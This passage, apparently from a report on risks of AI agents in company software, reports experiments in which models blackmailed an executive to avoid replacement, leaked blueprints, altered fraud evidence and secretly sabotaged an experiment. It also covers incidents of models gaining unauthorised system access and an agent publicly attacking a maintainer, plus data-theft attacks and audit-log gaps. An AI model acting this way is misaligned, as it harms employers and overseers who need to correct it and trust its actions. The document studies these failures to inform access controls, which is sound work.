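An office could have a similar problem if one agent collects receipts, another compares them with the travel policy and a third pays. Each may do its own job correctly while none checks whether the company has already paid the claim. The study didn't test such a workflow, but the company could easily copy its remedy by making one agent or employee responsible for the whole payment.

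### Agents that blackmailed to avoid replacement

The failures so far look like carelessness or poor judgment. In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tested for deliberate harm by giving 16 models from several developers the role of Alex, an agent that could read all of a fictional company's email and send messages without approval.

In the main scenario, Alex has instructions to serve American interests, but the company is now taking a more global approach. Alex learns from the emails that an executive called Kyle will replace it at 5 p.m. with a model that shares the company's new aims. It also learns that Kyle is having an affair. Nobody tells Alex to blackmail him. In a second scenario, what appears to be a rival company asks Alex for confidential defence blueprints.

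The researchers ran each version 100 times per model. The table shows how often some of the models caused harm:

| Model | Blackmail, with conflicting goals and a threat of replacement | Blackmail, with only the threat | Leak of blueprints, with only conflicting goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
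| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0% | 6% |

When the models faced neither a threat nor conflicting goals, none blackmailed anyone, and only one leaked the blueprints, in a single run. Rules such as a ban on using personal affairs as leverage reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

The main criticism is that the conditions were contrived, which Anthropic acknowledged. The researchers kept revising the scenarios to make two Claude models misbehave more often. They also removed harmless alternatives: colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind, and the chief executive was unreachable. The experiments therefore show what models can do when only a harmful action serves their goal, but the rates can't be used to estimate how often this happens in an office. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

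Another objection is that the models may have recognised the story as a test and played along. In a further experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before acting. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested. This counts against the objection, though a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reaches a decision.

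Later models do much better in these scenarios. *From 8B to Frontier*, a 2026 follow-up that tested 22 models from nine developers, found that OpenAI and Anthropic had largely eliminated the behaviour in their latest models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. But it warns that these models seem very good at detecting tests, so their good behaviour may not fully carry over to real use.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for new kinds of failure. In one scenario, a founder who is closing his company has paid himself a suspicious $35,000. He asks the agent on his laptop to tidy the company's files so that the payment disappears. DeepSeek V4 altered records that could serve as evidence in all 20 of its runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In 11 of 20 runs of another scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro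 secretly sabotaged an experiment that it had objected to.

The researchers searched for situations that would produce failures and adjusted them to particular models, so the results aren't a fair ranking of the models. They suggest that solving the blackmail problem doesn't solve related ones, since GPT-5.5 did well in the old scenarios and badly in this one. The fraud scenario may also matter more to companies, because the agent only has to obey a dishonest employee who has permission to edit the files, whereas blackmail requires it to turn against its employer. Too much initiative is also risky. In some runs GPT-5.5 warned the investors from the founder's laptop, which would be a serious breach of confidence if its suspicion were wrong.

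### Incidents outside the laboratory

The clearest incident on an enterprise platform that involved no attacker is Copilot's error with confidential emails, which customers reported and Microsoft confirmed. Microsoft blamed faulty code, so the incident is weak evidence about how models themselves use their access.

The best-documented cases of models going too far on their own come from security testing. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of what the models had done. The search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic discovered the fourth, from January 2026, only when it assembled material for an outside evaluator. A company with good logs could also overlook what its agents did.

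Lynch and colleagues mention a case closer to ordinary work. A maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to get the decision reversed. Anyone could confirm that the attack existed, but its text alone doesn't show how much the agent's owner influenced it.

These incidents establish that models can overstep in the real world. They don't show how often agents on Copilot, Agentforce or ServiceNow do so.

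### Stronger models inherit old access

Companies usually grant access to a product, while the vendor decides which models run inside it. This is the basis of an argument that connects today's fairly small failures to much more severe risks:

1. A company connects an agent to its email, invoices and personnel records while the model behind it is weak. It accepts the risk because the agent can't do much.
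2. The vendor replaces the model with a stronger one, as Microsoft has done in Copilot.
3. The agent keeps its permissions, stored logins and links to other agents.
4. The stronger model can do more with them.
5. After several replacements, a very capable model has access that the company never decided to give it.

WorkBench illustrates the fourth step. GPT-4 completed less than half of its tasks, while Claude Fable 5 completed nearly all of them with largely the same office tools. A stronger model could make Ruth's payroll agent more capable in the same way. A weak model might need an exact request to find a salary, while a stronger one could work it out from pay dates, job titles and team lists, still using Ruth's login.

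If a future model pursued harmful goals of its own, it might already be connected to email, payments and user accounts at thousands of companies. Those companies would all be using the same model, so they could all have the problem at once. This is the most speculative part of the argument. The blackmail experiments show that models can act against a company under extreme pressure, but they don't show that a model would do so in ordinary use. Permissions would also still limit what a model could do, however capable it was.

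Vendors evaluate new models before releasing them, which helps. Developers greatly reduced the blackmail behaviour after they learned of it, and harmful mistakes on WorkBench became much rarer. But Sadon and colleagues found that a newer model can be worse than its predecessor, and Srinivasan and colleagues found that tests of a single agent don't predict what a team of agents will do. A vendor also can't test a model with every customer's permissions, and doesn't know, for example, that Ruth's agent can read the whole salary table.

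Tenants can also restrict models, but Microsoft's settings for this mainly determine which company processes the data, so opting out of processing on OpenAI's computers didn't completely keep GPT-5.6 out of Copilot. A company can instead reduce the agent's permissions, which works with any model, but someone has to notice that the model has changed and decide that the old permissions are now too broad.

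The most hopeful reply is that companies can learn from early failures while the damage is small. ServiceNow, for example, found in a test that its personnel agent could change salaries, before an employee exploited the fault. If weak agents make many small mistakes, companies can correct permissions and add checks before stronger models arrive. On this view, connecting agents early is safer than waiting and then giving a very capable model broad access all at once.

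This works best for mistakes that people can see. At the WorkBench rates, a company that gave its agent 1,000 tasks a week would have had 260 harmful mistakes a week with GPT-4 and would have 19 with Claude Fable 5. The improvement also gives employees less reason to keep checking. Some failures are hard to notice, such as an agent's false report that it has updated a record. Others, such as secretly replacing the data for an experiment, may require more skill than a weak model has, so a company wouldn't learn about them from early mistakes.

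## Do the newer controls reduce what agents can reach?

Some controls show a company what its agents are doing, and others limit what the agents can do. With a list of agents, an administrator could see that a payroll agent exists, but the agent could still read every salary. Removing its access to the salary table would prevent that, even if nobody checked the list.

Vendors often sell both kinds of control in one product. As of November 2026, Microsoft was selling its agent registry but still testing most of the controls that restrict an agent automatically.

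### What Agent 365 shows

Microsoft put Agent 365 on general sale on 1 May 2026. *What's New in Agent 365* (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026) divides its functions into observing, governing and securing agents.

The registry lists each agent with its owner, its tools and the platform it comes from. For agents on some outside platforms, Microsoft says it also records users' requests, the agent's actions and the other agents it called. These records help a company work out its aggregate exposure, but they cover only calls that have already happened. If ServiceNow's sorting agent had never called the record-keeping agent before the planted ticket arrived, the records would have shown no link between them.

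Agent identities make this information easier to act on because an administrator can apply access policies to a single agent's Entra account. The options vary by platform.

### What Agent 365 can restrict

On 19 October 2026, Microsoft announced controls that tighten as an agent becomes riskier. *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) compares agents to employees who already have access to the company's systems.

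Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026) explains how the controls work. Microsoft gives each agent a risk score based on signals such as its identity, the data it uses and its network activity. The score rises when the agent's behaviour departs from what its user or company intended. Microsoft's software can then respond in several ways:

- stop the agent from changing anything but let it keep reading
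- restrict the data and network connections it can use
- end its temporary permissions early
- require a person to approve high-impact actions
- shut the agent down

If an expenses agent that usually reads 50 claims a day reads 3,000 and starts approving them, removing its write access would stop the approvals. But the agent could keep reading, which is enough for a thief who has a way to get the data out. The score would have to rise within minutes to stop a theft as fast as the one from Cloudflare. It might not rise at all in an attack like EchoLeak, where Copilot reads a few files to answer an ordinary question.

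The more restrictive functions also need more expensive licences:

| Function | Shows or limits | Status | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent registry | Shows | On sale since May 2026 | Basic list included in Microsoft 365 Business plans |
| Risk score | Shows | Preview since November 2026 | E7, or Agent 365 plus Defender for Endpoint Plan 2 |
| Access rules that tighten with risk | Limits | Private preview in October 2026 | Same as the risk score |
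| Permissions that end with the task | Limits | Private preview in October 2026 | Same as the risk score |

Agent 365 costs $15 per user per month on its own, according to Redmondmag's *Microsoft Agent 365 Goes Live as Company Unveils E7 Suite* (2026). E7, which includes Agent 365 and also replaces other licences, costs $99. Digital Matters expects most small nonprofits won't have the new risk controls this year.

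In November, Microsoft (2026) also began a preview that extends Privileged Identity Management to agents. This system grants powerful rights temporarily, so an agent could hold the right to create accounts for an hour instead of all year.

### Rules about sensitive data

Data loss prevention (DLP) policies, which didn't yet cover Cowork when it went on sale, limit agents directly. By November they covered Copilot, Copilot Chat and Cowork, according to Hoitingh (2026), in *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview*. A company can use them to stop these products from:

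- processing files and emails with certain sensitivity labels
- answering prompts that contain sensitive data, such as card numbers
- sending such prompts to an outside web search

If an organisation's policy blocks a document that Copilot needs, Copilot tells the user that it left out some relevant content because of the policy. *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026) describes how companies can now add a link to their own explanation. This helps users understand why an answer is incomplete, but they still have to find the missing information themselves.

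The rules have two important gaps. A rule based on labels doesn't protect a salary list that nobody has labelled. Microsoft can automatically label up to 500,000 files per tenant per day, so a company with ten million files would need at least 20 days to label them all. Hoitingh warns that the policies also don't scan files that users upload directly into a prompt. Even a correctly configured rule can fail, as the confidential-email error in February showed.

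### The nearest equivalents at Salesforce and ServiceNow

Salesforce's list of trusted addresses limits where its agents can send data. Companies can also put conditions, such as the online shop's €100 limit on refunds, into the automation behind an action.

ServiceNow's AI Control Tower, which includes a log of agents' actions, does more to monitor agents than to limit them. ServiceNow's supervised mode and separate agent teams limit them more strongly.

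Connecting both platforms to Agent 365 lets administrators view the agents in one place, but a company still has to set the refund limit in Salesforce and the agent teams in ServiceNow.

### When Copilot left no trace in the log

In July 2025, Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording it in the audit log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* reports that this could happen by accident or because a user deliberately caused it. For example, an employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential plans through Copilot without leaving the usual record.

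Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it on 17 August 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. Microsoft told Pistachio that it didn't plan to notify customers. Michael Bargury of Zenity had disclosed the same problem a year earlier, so the flaw may have affected logs for at least that long.

On 29 August, twelve days after the fix, Knowles and colleagues at Datadog identified the separate gap in Copilot Studio's logs. An entry in these logs is still good evidence that something happened, but some activity may not have been logged. If a company is investigating a leak from the summer of 2025, a log that shows no access isn't enough to clear an employee.

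Korman and the Datadog researchers both found the gaps by performing an action and checking whether it appeared in the log. Any company can repeat this test regularly with a dummy file. The test matters more as Microsoft adds automatic controls, because a risk score based on incomplete records may stay low while an agent misbehaves.

### Where a company can cut access

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, distinguish five levels at which someone or something holds authority. In the expenses example, a company could narrow access at each of them:

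1. The user: Tom asks about his Berlin trip, so his request gives the agent no reason to look at anyone else's claims.
2. The organisation: the company decides which tools the agent has.
3. The main agent: it receives permission only for Tom's claims, and only until it has answered.
4. Helper agents: one that summarises receipts gets no right to approve claims.
5. The system that holds the data: the expense system checks every request and rejects any that go beyond Tom's task.

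Access should shrink at each step, but it often grows because a helper agent has its own login with broad permissions. The last check is especially valuable because it works even if the model has misunderstood Tom or followed a stranger's instructions. Surapani and colleagues argue that a model's decision to call a tool should count only as a request that other software can refuse.

Ordinary permissions are often too broad for agents. Permission to send email, for example, doesn't specify which recipients or which task it covers. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and concluded that the main unsolved problems are checking actions as they happen and limiting what agents can do in combination. They also recommend considering whether to revoke access when an agent's model changes, which would address the risk of stronger models inheriting old permissions.

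### Permissions for one task at a time

Companies rarely adjust an employee's permissions for each task because somebody would have to do it by hand. An agent receives its task as text, so software can read the request and work out which permissions it needs. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes doing this in three stages. Suppose Tom asks an agent to summarise a supplier's emails:

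1. A fixed list sets the most that any agent in the sales department may have.
2. A classifier reads Tom's request and estimates which permissions it requires. It needs more confidence to grant a dangerous permission than a harmless one.
3. Fixed rules remove dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and sending email outside the company, unless company policy allows them.

The agent receives only the permissions that remain, in this case probably just the right to read email. If one of the supplier's emails contains an instruction to send a file, the agent has no permission to send it. The classifier doesn't read the supplier's emails, so instructions in them can't cause it to grant more permissions.

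To test this, Noyan had a language model write 600 tasks for an invented company with six departments and label which of 15 permissions each task needed. A human expert independently labelled 60 of the tasks and disagreed with the model on 20. The expert then reviewed those 20 and decided that their own labels were wrong in ten cases and the model's in eight, with two unclear. The model's labels therefore seem fairly good, but the same person checked both sets.

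Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small classifier on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. Noyan gave each of the 15 permissions one to three points depending on its danger, for a total of 31. The department limits alone removed 27.9% of the points and left an average of about 11 permissions per task. The limits and the classifier together removed 84.4% of the points and left an average of between two and three permissions.

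These percentages can mislead, because a system that refused every permission would score 100%. They are also measured against an agent with all 15 permissions, which is a worse starting point than many real agents. But the classifier also removed 78.3% of the points that remained under the department limits, so its benefit doesn't depend only on that extreme starting point.

The main drawback was that the full system withheld at least one necessary permission in 23 of the 100 tasks. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system should do this in fewer than 10% of tasks, and no version met both that target and the one for accuracy. When Noyan tried a larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the classifier, it withheld a necessary permission in only 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 23% for the small classifier.

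The fixed rules about combinations added nothing when the classifier worked. If an attacker got around the classifier, the rules would cut the danger by 11.5 to 13.6% in three departments, but would also block 6 to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Many of the analysts' tasks failed because the agent could both read uploaded files and contact websites, though no task needed both. Noyan suggests blocking the second action only when an agent tries to do both, but hasn't tested this.

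All the tasks were legitimate, so the experiment didn't test how easily an attacker could fool the classifier. The permissions were also coarse. In Ruth's case, a right to read the payroll database would cover both Tom's salary and Maria's, so even a perfect classifier couldn't grant access to one without the other.

On longer tasks, an agent may also discover halfway through that it needs more access. For example, an agent investigating a software fault may start with a ticket and then need the program's code. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes letting the agent acquire temporary permissions from a limited budget. More powerful permissions use more of the budget, and permissions also use more as the agent approaches a combination similar to Willison's three conditions for data theft. In this version, the ability to make changes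 counts as much as the ability to send data out.

The multiplier is 1 ÷ (1 − p), where p is the share of the three already present, so it is 1.5 when one is present and 3 when two are. The system refuses the third. An agent that has read a stranger's email is treated as exposed to untrusted text for the rest of the session, even after it loses access to the inbox. This design could stop many data thefts, but nobody has yet shown how well it works in practice.

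### Can employees set the limits?

Letting employees write rules for their own agents might solve both the coarse permissions and the constant approvals. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such rules in August 2026 with 113 Americans who did not work in software. Participants supervised a fictional assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven went too far, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

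One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions automatically and sent the other ten, including all seven that went too far, to the participant to decide. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model decides when to ask | Participants write rules |
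|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when asked about an excessive action | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average number of approval requests | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |

The participants who wrote rules got the weakest protection. The difference was statistically significant compared with the first group, but not with the second after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rule-writers also didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing the rules.

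The rules failed mainly because participants left most decisions for later. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and later approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two excessive actions and no necessary ones, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it. Participants couldn't know this when they wrote their rules, so "ask" was an understandable choice.

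Some of the excessive actions were also fairly harmless, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved. The day was fictional, so participants might be more careful with their own bank accounts, though they might be less careful at work, where the money and files belong to someone else.

The results suggest that a company's administrators should set the most important limits themselves. Employees could still make narrower choices, such as letting an agent email a supplier they contact every week but requiring it to ask before writing to anyone new. Yan suggests that software could propose rules like this after a user has made the same choice several times.

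### The cost of tighter limits

If a company's agents handled 1,000 tasks a day and the software wrongly withheld something in 23% of them, employees would have to deal with 230 incomplete tasks. At two minutes each, that would take nearly eight hours. They may start approving everything to keep up, which would leave the limits protecting very little.

Parkinson and colleagues mention one vendor whose users approved 93% of their coding agent's requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

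The software itself adds little delay. Noyan cites benchmarks suggesting that a small classifier needs less than a second. Employees wait much longer if a missing permission needs approval from an administrator who is unavailable. DLP rules can also hinder work, because a rule that blocks every document labelled "Confidential" stops Copilot from answering legitimate questions about confidential contracts.

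A company can estimate how much useful work the rules would block before enforcing them. In Noyan's observe-only mode, the agent keeps its department's permissions while the system records what it would have blocked. After a month, the company could correct the rules that would have stopped useful work. Agents can still reach everything they could before while this mode is on, so a company shouldn't use it indefinitely.

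Removing permissions that an agent never uses blocks no current work and needs no classifier. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis in which accounts used only 1% of their cloud permissions.

### Which failures would the controls have stopped?

The table assumes that each control works as designed and that the company has set it up correctly.

| Control | Would have stopped or reduced | Would not have stopped |
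|---|---|---|
| Registry and logs | None directly, but could have revealed ServiceNow's forgotten example agent | EchoLeak, ForcedLeak, SearchLeak or ReLeak |
| Agent identity with narrow permissions | ServiceNow's ticket attack and the salary changes in its own test | EchoLeak, because Copilot used the victim's permissions |
| Access that shrinks as risk rises | Possibly repeated misuse, such as hundreds of unusual salary lookups | A single theft that looks like ordinary work |
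| DLP rules | Theft of labelled files through EchoLeak or ReLeak | Theft of unlabelled files, or the February error, where the rule itself failed |
| Permissions for one task | The ticket attack, and the Agentforce attack that emailed out customer data | Thefts through image addresses, which needed no permission to send email |
| Approval by a person | The ticket attack, if the administrator had refused | BodySnatcher, because the attacker approved his own request |

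Task-based permissions probably wouldn't have stopped BodySnatcher either. The impostor openly asked for a new administrator account, so the classifier could have judged that the task required permission to create one. None of these controls would have stopped the Drift thieves, who used stolen tokens instead of an agent.
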